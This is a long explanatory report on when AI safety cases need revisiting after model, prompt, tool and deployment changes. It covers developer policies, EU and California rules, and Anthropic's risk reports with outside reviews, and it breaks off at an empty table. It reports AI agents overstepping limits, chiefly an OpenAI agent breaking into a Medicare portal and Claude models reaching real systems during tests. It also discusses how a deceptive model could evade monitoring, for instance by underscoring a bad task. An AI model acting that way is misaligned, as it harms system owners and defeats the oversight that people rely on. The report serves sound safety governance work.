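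A prompt change can pass a company's internal tests and still have unexpected effects. To make its coding assistant, Claude Code, less wordy, Anthropic released an instruction on 16 April 2026 to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

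The loss of quality was small, 3% on one test, and was not a safety incident. But if an instruction about length can make a model write worse code, a similar instruction might make it leave out a warning. For example, a hospital assistant limited to 100 words may drop the sentence about when to call an ambulance.

Anthropic had made two other changes to Claude Code in the preceding weeks, and each affected different users at different times. The combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which the company at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in complaints. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems either. One of the changes introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a conversation, which made Claude seem forgetful. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic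 took over a week to find it after complaints began.

### Tools and time to think

A new tool affects an inability argument more directly than a new prompt does, because the model can use the tool to do what it could not do alone. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the o3 model's scores with and without tools. On a hard mathematics competition for school students, o3 scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% when it could write and run Python programs. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult questions from many academic fields, it scored 20.3% without tools and 24.9% with Python and a web browser.

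These figures show why a developer cannot apply a standard correction for tools, although the models of late 2026 are much stronger than o3 and neither test measures a dangerous ability. In the mathematics competition, Python removed more than four-fifths of the errors, probably because many were calculation slips or cases that a program could check one by one. In the exam, most errors remained. A tool helps most when it supplies the only thing the model lacked, so the developer needs to know why the model failed the original test.

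When version 1 of the retailer's assistant failed the fraud tests, it might have been able to write a convincing refund request and lacked only a way to send it and a list of customers to target. The email account and the database supply both. The test results are still accurate for a model without tools, but they no longer support the claim about the assistant the retailer runs.

The developer also needs to reassess the safeguards. Its filter checks what the model writes to shoppers, but may not check the commands the model sends to the database. Incoming email also gives strangers a new way to influence the model, since anyone can send a message containing instructions that the model might follow. A red team that attacked the assistant only through the chat window has not tested attacks by email.

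Changing how long a model reasons has a similar effect, although few people would call it a change to the product. Anthropic lets Claude Code users choose an effort level, and says that longer thinking generally produces better output. In March 2026 the company lowered the default from high to medium to avoid long delays. Its tests showed only slightly lower intelligence, but users said the product felt less intelligent, and most of them kept the default setting. Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

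An inability argument must hold at the highest effort setting anyone can choose. A developer that tested a model only at medium effort would have no evidence about what it can do at high effort. Lowering the setting doesn't weaken an inability argument, but it could weaken a good-behaviour argument if the model needs the extra reasoning to notice that a request is suspicious.

### The Medicare portal breach

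In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website. It was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. This was one of many research questions that OpenAI used to train and evaluate the model, and the company expected it to use published statistics.

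The agent had trouble finding the figures. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for national health insurance statistics. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent did all this "with the objective of trying to find the information it was originally looking for".

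The model was experimental. OpenAI used it only internally and did not intend to release it, and it lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach "during internal training and evaluation". This case differs from that of the retailer's assistant that a hospital adopted, because no released product had gained new users or a new purpose. A safety case for ChatGPT would not have covered this model, and reviewing that case whenever a product's context changed would not have prevented the breach.

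The more likely cause was a capable model with access to the live internet and weak limits on what it could do there. If OpenAI had written a safety case for the exercise, it would presumably have relied on the assumption that a model looking for public statistics would stay within public pages. That assumption was wrong from the start for a model that could find its way into a server and kept trying after ordinary methods failed. The case is therefore more like the Nimrod's than that of a system whose safety case went out of date. However, OpenAI may once have used the same set-up safely with weaker models, and if so, the change that mattered was the improvement in the model.

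The changes OpenAI has made since the breach fit this explanation. The company restricted the models' network access and expanded monitoring. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that staff can now stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet. These are safeguards for internal work. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case could also inform decisions during development, such as whether to begin a training run, and the breach is a good reason to write one that early.

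Context still affected how much harm the agent could do. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). Asked whether a model could break into water, gas or oil facilities, Kwon said OpenAI did not know, because it would depend on each facility's security. An inability claim about hacking therefore depends partly on the security of other people's computers, which varies and which the developer cannot inspect.

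The consequences this time were limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

But it took OpenAI almost two months to find out. In July, in a separate incident, its agents hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. The company then reviewed what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. It emailed the Australian government about the breach on 10 September and said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. According to Gibson, however, OpenAI's public statement on 28 September included credentials among the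 things the agent had retrieved. Anyone who had revised a safety case based on the email would have had to revise it again less than three weeks later.

### When outsiders get more out of the same model

A model's measured abilities can grow after release even if the developer doesn't change the model. Users find better ways to word requests, and programmers write software that breaks a long task into steps, lets the model check its work, or runs several copies and picks the best answer.

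Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such methods, along with tools and some forms of fine-tuning, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. To compare the methods, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most methods it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. The estimates are rough, apply only to particular tasks, and are based on 2023 models. Developers have since built many of these methods into their products, so outsiders may have less left to gain.

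Even so, gains this large are a problem for inability arguments. A developer would certainly test a new model trained with five times the computing power before releasing it, but when outsiders get a similar gain from an old model, there is no release and nobody has to approve the change.

The one-year margin in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is meant to deal with this, using past trends to forecast how much such methods will add. If version 1 fell far short of passing every hacking test, a year's gains would probably not let it pass, and the argument can stand. If it only just failed, the developer has no margin and should not rely on the argument. But gains do not arrive evenly. A single clever program posted online could use up the whole margin early in the year, so the developer has to track what outsiders achieve as well as how much time has passed.

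Better methods can also defeat safeguards. The developer can respond by blocking a new jailbreak or withdrawing the model, unless it has published the weights and other people have copies. An inability argument for an open-weight model therefore has to hold for as long as anyone might use the model, with whatever tools and fine-tuning they choose.

### Models that learn while deployed

Each change described so far happened on a specific date, even when the developer did not know it. A model that learns while people use it changes a little all the time. Some products learn by saving notes about a user or a task and giving them to the model later, without changing its weights. In a more ambitious design, called continual learning, the weights themselves keep changing.

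Saved notes are already common. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The notes work a bit like a system prompt that grows automatically and differs for each user. A developer that tests the model with an empty memory repeats the mistake of the company that tested its search box on accounts with no ordering history.

If the weights change, the fine-tuning experiments are the closest evidence. A tutoring model that learns from thousands of conversations about school maths is in effect being fine-tuned on them, and its refusals might weaken as they did in the experiments. The comparison is loose, because a developer could mix examples of good behaviour into the learning or limit how much the weights can change. Even with these measures, the safety tests would have been run on the model as it was before its weights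 changed.

The GPT-4o update suggests that learning directly from users' ratings is another danger. OpenAI trained the model on ratings it had collected and tested it before release, but the released model was still sycophantic. A model that learned directly from the same ratings would have no testing stage and no release that anyone could stop. The developer might also have no good earlier version to restore, unless it had kept regular copies.

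A developer could treat a model that learns continuously more like ordinary software by saving a copy at intervals, testing it, and letting people use only copies that pass, though this would give up some of the benefit of continuous learning. Alternatively, the safety case could rely mainly on safeguards that do not learn, such as permissions and external filters, and make no claims about how the model itself will behave as it keeps learning.

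### Which changes leave a case intact?

Many changes do not need new tests, and a developer that reran every test after each one would have less time for the changes that do. A new payment page, a different logo or a corrected help article cannot affect a model that never receives them as input. Removing a tool or a permission leaves an inability argument intact, because the model can do less. But it can occasionally damage a safeguard, for example if the model used that tool to alert a human.

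Restoring an earlier version of a model usually restores its safety case too, as long as the tools, prompt and users have not changed in the meantime. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it had to be careful about stability, but it did not have to assess that model's safety from scratch.

A change may also affect only some of the products that use a model. The three faults in Claude Code and related products did not affect customers who connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models, even though the model names were the same. Those customers would not have needed to revise their products' safety cases, but they could know this only because Anthropic said so.

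People can easily misjudge which changes are harmless. The instruction about shorter answers seemed as minor as a new logo, but the model read it in every conversation. A reasonable rule is that a change needs no review if it does not alter the model's weights, what the model reads, what it can do, who uses it or how the safeguards around it work. Any other change needs at least a quick check of which claims depend on it, and there are methods for tracing these.

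The table applies the evidence to each type of argument. Experiments or incidents support the entries for fine-tuning, updates and prompts, while the entries for new settings and continual learning rest mainly on reasoning.

| Change | Inability | Safeguards | Good behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | **Retest** abilities close to the new data, and any test that counted refusals as failures | **Retest** refusals; external filters usually hold | **Retest**, including subjects outside the new data |
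| Fine-tuning on flawed or harmful data | **Retest**, as above | **Retest** all | **Retest** all |
| Update by the developer | **Retest** | **Retest** | **Retest** the finished combination, and look for problems no existing test covers |
| New system prompt | Usually holds | **Retest** refusals | **Retest** |
| More reasoning effort | **Retest** at the highest setting available | **Retest** | **Retest** a sample |
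| New tool or permission | **Retest** with the tool | **Retest**, including attacks through the tool | **Retest** on tasks that use the tool |
| New users, tasks or setting | Holds if the tests did not depend on the setting | **Retest** against the new users and what they might attempt | **Retest** on the new tasks |
| Outsiders find better methods | **Retest** with those methods once they might exceed the margin | **Retest** against new jailbreaks | Usually holds for ordinary users |
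| Memory or continual learning | **Retest** at intervals if the weights change or the model saves new methods | **Retest** at intervals | **Retest** at intervals, with realistic memories |
| Fewer tools or permissions | Holds | Check that no safeguard used them | Usually holds; **retest** tasks that used them |
| Return to an earlier version | Holds if nothing else has changed | Holds if nothing else has changed | Holds if nothing else has changed |
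| Change the model never sees, such as a new logo | Holds | Holds | Holds |

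## What must AI developers do when a model changes, and do they do it?

AI developers must reassess a model after a big enough change, but they mostly decide which changes are big enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy for managing the most severe risks from their models. Laws in the European Union and California, and soon New York, add further duties.

These policies cover a narrower range of harm than the NHS standards, focusing on catastrophes such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's policy covers only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, as The Decoder reported when the company revised it. Probably none of the three policies would have required a review of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

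### From fixed numbers to judgement

The first versions of the policies tracked a model's effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the methods raises effective compute fourfold. Two of the companies also set a time limit, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model without much extra computing.

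| Company | First trigger for new tests | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months of other improvements | A report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when Anthropic judges a model significantly more capable or more risky |
| OpenAI | More than twofold growth, or a major advance in methods | Any new or updated deployment that might reach a dangerous capability its safeguards don't yet address |
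| Google DeepMind | Sixfold growth, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | Regular tests of its most powerful models |

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for moving away from numerical testing rules. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, introducing the present system.

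Computing power was always a crude measure, because a new tool can matter more than a longer training run. But people inside the company could use the number to check whether it had kept its promise. Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. It would be much harder to show that a company took too long to decide that a model was "significantly more capable".

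### What triggers a new assessment now?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every model it has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do.

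Because the comparison is with models already analysed, a series of small updates should not add up to a large change that nobody has examined. But an analysis in a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each new model, counts, so the baseline can move up with every release even if the analysis is short.

New tools, new kinds of customer and fine-tuning by customers are not triggers in themselves. Anthropic must track changes to any safeguard that a Risk Report describes and report the noteworthy ones, usually in the next Risk Report, so the public could wait six months to hear of them. It is sometimes quicker. In the changelog to its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) lists corrections it made after release, when it replaced one safeguard with another that sends certain requests to a different model.

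OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses more on how people can use a model. It treats a significant change in deployment conditions as a reason for a new assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. It also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. It sets no time limit for reassessment, so an unchanged model may never need one, even if outsiders learn to get much more out of it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach.

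In August 2026, test results triggered OpenAI's process before it released a model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, and announced this the next day. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

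Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) is the only one of the three policies that requires documents called safety cases. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching a "critical capability level", at which they could cause severe harm without safeguards. If a model reaches one, DeepMind writes a safety case before releasing it, and for some capabilities also before large-scale internal use. It also commits to updating the case after release as red-teaming and its understanding of the threats progress. But the framework does not list the changes that would reopen a case. Outside reviewers found the same gap in DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

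### Who signs, and who can refuse?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. The RSO also approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The company then sends the report to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it.

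The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the argument depends heavily on "marginal risk", the idea that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. This exception is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify doing almost anything its competitors do.

The policy doesn't say what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The RSO's approval is formally required, but the RSO works for the organisation that wants the release, as a hospital's CSO does. Anthropic has added some protections that the NHS standards lack: at least 200 employees see the complete report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the RSO must go to at least one board member.

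At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The group can object to the decision but cannot block it. The board can reverse the decision, although its members are further from the evidence.

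*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and welcomed its coverage of misaligned models in internal use. But it criticized the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, and said it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". Without a required level of confidence, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little basis for its objections.

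At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must judge the safety case adequate. The framework does not name any individual who must sign, so an outsider cannot tell which people have to approve the safety case.

### When must a developer update its report under EU rules?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

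The Code requires the developer of each such model to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so the developer has to write its own review triggers before release.

The developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

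- one of the conditions that the developer listed has come about
- the model's capabilities or behaviour have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use
- people are using the model differently, or have built it into different systems
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one
- new findings cast doubt on the original tests, or much better tests have become available

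This covers all four ways a sound safety case goes out of date. It is also broader than clause 7.3 of DCB0160, which leaves out changes in how a hospital uses its software.

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before making the change available. If the update has another cause, the developer must finish both within a reasonable time. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it is about to release a more capable model. The developer must include a changelog in each updated report and send the report to the AI Office within five working days.

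The developer still decides what "materially" covers, but the AI Office can question that decision. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public will see less, because the Code requires developers to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that helps to reduce risk.

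### When does a customer who fine-tunes take on these duties?

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the customer also takes on the duties for systemic risk. A customer who doesn't know how much computing power the original used applies a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

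Hardly any customer will reach this. Suppose the retailer in the invented example fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, of past conversations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 100 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the retailer would become a provider once it had used 10²⁵ operations of its own. It has used less than a millionth of that.

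The Commission's computing-power threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies the paperwork of a frontier developer. But computing power is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. If fine-tuning uses less than the threshold, the original developer is still responsible for its own model, but nobody has to write a Model Report on the fine-tuned version.

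The AI Act partly closes this gap with separate rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what the system is for. A hospital that turned the retailer's assistant into a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first would take on a provider's duties under those rules, even if it had not fine-tuned the model.

### What counts as "substantially modified" in California?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In that report, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks, its results and the role of outside evaluators.

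The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models and have different duties. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices match SB 53 and the EU Code.

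Large developers must follow the framework they have published, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These promises used to be voluntary, and the penalties give companies a reason to promise less, or to use vaguer words, the next time they revise the framework. They may revise it at any time, as long as they publish a material change within 30 days and justify it.

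SB 53 also covers internal use, which matters after OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it mostly follows California's approach, including the duty to report on substantially modified models, so it also leaves developers to decide what counts as "substantially modified". It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

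### How Anthropic carried one argument from model to model

Anthropic has published enough risk reports for readers to follow one argument across several models. The argument is about misalignment, particularly the risk that a model Anthropic relies on for its own work might sabotage that work, for example by altering safety research results.

| Report | Main models | Risk, according to Anthropic |
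|---|---|---|
| Pilot, summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report (2025) assessed risk as of early summer 2025. Anthropic also applied that assessment to future models, within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

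Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6, *Risk Report* (2026), rests on four claims: experience gives little reason to expect hidden harmful goals, tests found none, the model could not defeat those tests, and it had only a limited ability to reason in secret or carry out long tasks alone. The last two are inability arguments. Anthropic separately assessed a model for government customers and a variant of Opus 4.6 with fewer refusals, rather than assuming that the conclusions held for every version of its models.

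The first claim is the one that carries over most directly from model to model. In *Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update (2026)*, on Mythos Preview, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People have used the earlier models a great deal, including for important work.
2. Those models were not good enough at deception to hide a consistent harmful goal through all that use.
3. Nobody saw the warning signs such a goal would have produced, so the models probably didn't have one.
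4. Anthropic developed the new model in a similar way, so it probably doesn't have one either.

Step 4 gets weaker as the difference between the models grows. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors, so it gave the argument less weight. Anthropic still counted the argument as some evidence, because the parts of development that matter most for alignment had stayed similar.

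Another piece of old evidence became weaker for the same reason. Anthropic had deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But it had used Claude Sonnet 4 models. Mythos Preview was much more capable, which Anthropic said significantly limited its confidence that the result would generalise.

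Anthropic also reused the description of the threat and six of the eight routes to harm from the February report. It left out the other two, sabotage inside other AI companies and governments, because only a small group of customers could use Mythos Preview. That was reasonable at the time, but it made the conclusion depend on the limited release. The August report covers models in wider use and again includes a claim about harm from external use.

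Most of the other evidence was new. Anthropic tested the model's alignment and its ability to keep secrets, reviewed how staff were using it, and checked its training for tasks that might reward seeking power. For the last check, Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to score each training task from 0 to 100. The scoring failed for 0.3% of tasks, and none of the rest scored above 18. Staff reviewed the failures and every task that scored above 5. The check could find accidental problems in a very large set of tasks, but it is weaker evidence against a deceptive model, which could have given a bad task a low score so that no human looked at it.

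Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the report to say that a red team had tested one key component of the system that monitors training, not the whole system. The company had also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

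Unlike the pilot, the April report did not claim to cover future models. Anthropic said that the assessment "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models" because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. It said it would probably redo the analysis after any training run that could change the result.

The contents of the August report, also titled *Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)*, show that experience with earlier models is now one of four supports for the claim that unknown and severe misalignment is very unlikely. They also list as a limitation that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes. If so, step 2 of the argument is weaker, because a clean record is less informative when the model could have hidden its misbehaviour.

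Events outside the argument did more to change the rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in three of these incidents. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator let the models reach the internet. In a fourth incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

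Two more releases followed within about three months. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, a judgement it said it held with some uncertainty, and adopted the August rating for alignment. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, the company was presenting its alignment assessment "as a Delta", in Mowshowitz's words (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), meaning as a list of differences from an earlier one. This saves work, but readers have to go back to the earlier assessment to see whether the unchanged parts still apply to the new model.

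### What the outside reviewers said

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports, and its comments seem to have had some effect. METR (2026) reviewed the first version of the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and then a revised version it received on 3 March. When METR published both reviews on 12 March, Anthropic had not yet updated the public version.

METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response to the points under discussion.

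METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The reviewers' access varied a great deal:

- For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.
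- For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and wrote up its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before they appeared in public.
- For the section of the August report on misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, read only the internal report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.
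- For a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw extensive internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

A hospital's CSO has a similar difficulty when trying to see how a manufacturer ran a test, though METR sees much that it cannot publish. Anthropic's weaknesses are also easier to find because few other developers have let an outsider publish this much criticism of their risk reports.

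### A threshold that the company judges for itself

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

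Anthropic revised its description of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down just as much, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic says that it wants to detect runaway acceleration and that this has been hard to define. That may well be right, but the company was also narrowing the threshold as its models approached it.

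By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the policy and METR's study that the company had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence. If Cotra is right, the company had met the trigger for a compulsory outside review without recognising it, although METR was by then reviewing parts of the report anyway.

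Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The 2026 policy contains no such general promise. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace of AI development.

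On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy allows this pause but does not require it, so the company can end it when it chooses.

### Have developers kept their promises?

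Before the new laws applied, several developers published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release.

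Google's and OpenAI's replies both depend on how terms are defined. A model can be called "experimental" even if millions of people can use it, and an improvement on an earlier model doesn't have to count as "frontier". Under SB 53, a developer could similarly argue that an update was not a substantial modification.

The best-known complaint under SB 53 also concerns the meaning of a developer's own words. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as "high". The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models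 that could also act alone for long periods. A company that interprets its own framework after the fact will usually find a reading that it has satisfied, so the complaint is a good test of whether the attorney general will accept such a reading.

Anthropic itself reported the most serious known lapse. It uses classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February.

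The February report had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as very low but not negligible, and had listed real-time classifiers among the protections. The claim about classifiers was already wrong when Anthropic published the report. Repeating the red-teaming after each new model would not have revealed the problem, because the classifiers themselves worked. To find it, someone had to check where they were switched on. The danger was probably smaller than the number of chats suggests, because contractors are a limited group and the company can identify them.

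Even a prompt report is out of date by the time people read it. Anthropic published its August report on 14 August, but it described the situation as of 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while".

Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its risk assessments were right. The reviewer could therefore find a late report, and perhaps the missing classifiers, but not a weak continuity argument. In the EU, the Commission's powers are four months old, and it must ask for information and hear from the developer before it can impose a fine.

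There appears to be no count of AI developers' compliance comparable to the NHS study's. That study relied on freedom of information requests, which AI companies have no duty to answer. An outsider can check whether a developer published a report with each model it announced, but cannot count the updates it never announced or those it decided were too small to report.

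## How can a safety case be updated without being rebuilt?

Rewriting a whole safety case after every change would be too slow for a product that changes every week or two, so engineers try to redo only the affected parts. Change impact analysis traces which claims a change affects. Dividing the safety case into modules limits how far those effects can spread. Safety performance indicators warn when a claim may no longer be true in practice. For some medical devices, makers also agree a predetermined change control plan with the regulator, which lists the changes they may make later and the tests each change must pass.

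### Tracing what a change affects

Kelly and McDermid's method works on a safety case drawn as a diagram. Each claim, assumption and piece of evidence has its own box, and lines show which boxes support which. When something changes, the team assesses the damage and then repairs it:

1. Mark every box that the change contradicts, such as a test result, an assumption or the description of the system.
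2. Follow the lines from each marked box to the claims that depend on it. If the box describes the setting, check everything argued for that setting.
3. Decide whether each affected piece of evidence still stands, needs repeating or is void.
4. Repair the argument with new tests, new safeguards or a weaker claim.
5. Treat each repair as another change, and trace its effects too.

Software can follow the lines, but deciding whether evidence still stands takes someone who knows why it was convincing in the first place.

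Suppose the retailer wants to connect its shopping assistant to an email account and the customer database. The developer cleared the assistant for text chat without tools and has already retested it after the retailer's fine-tuning. The change contradicts the words "text chat" in the top claim and "no tools" in the description of the tests. The lines from those boxes lead to all three supporting claims, but some of the evidence is still valid.

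| Claim | Evidence or assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
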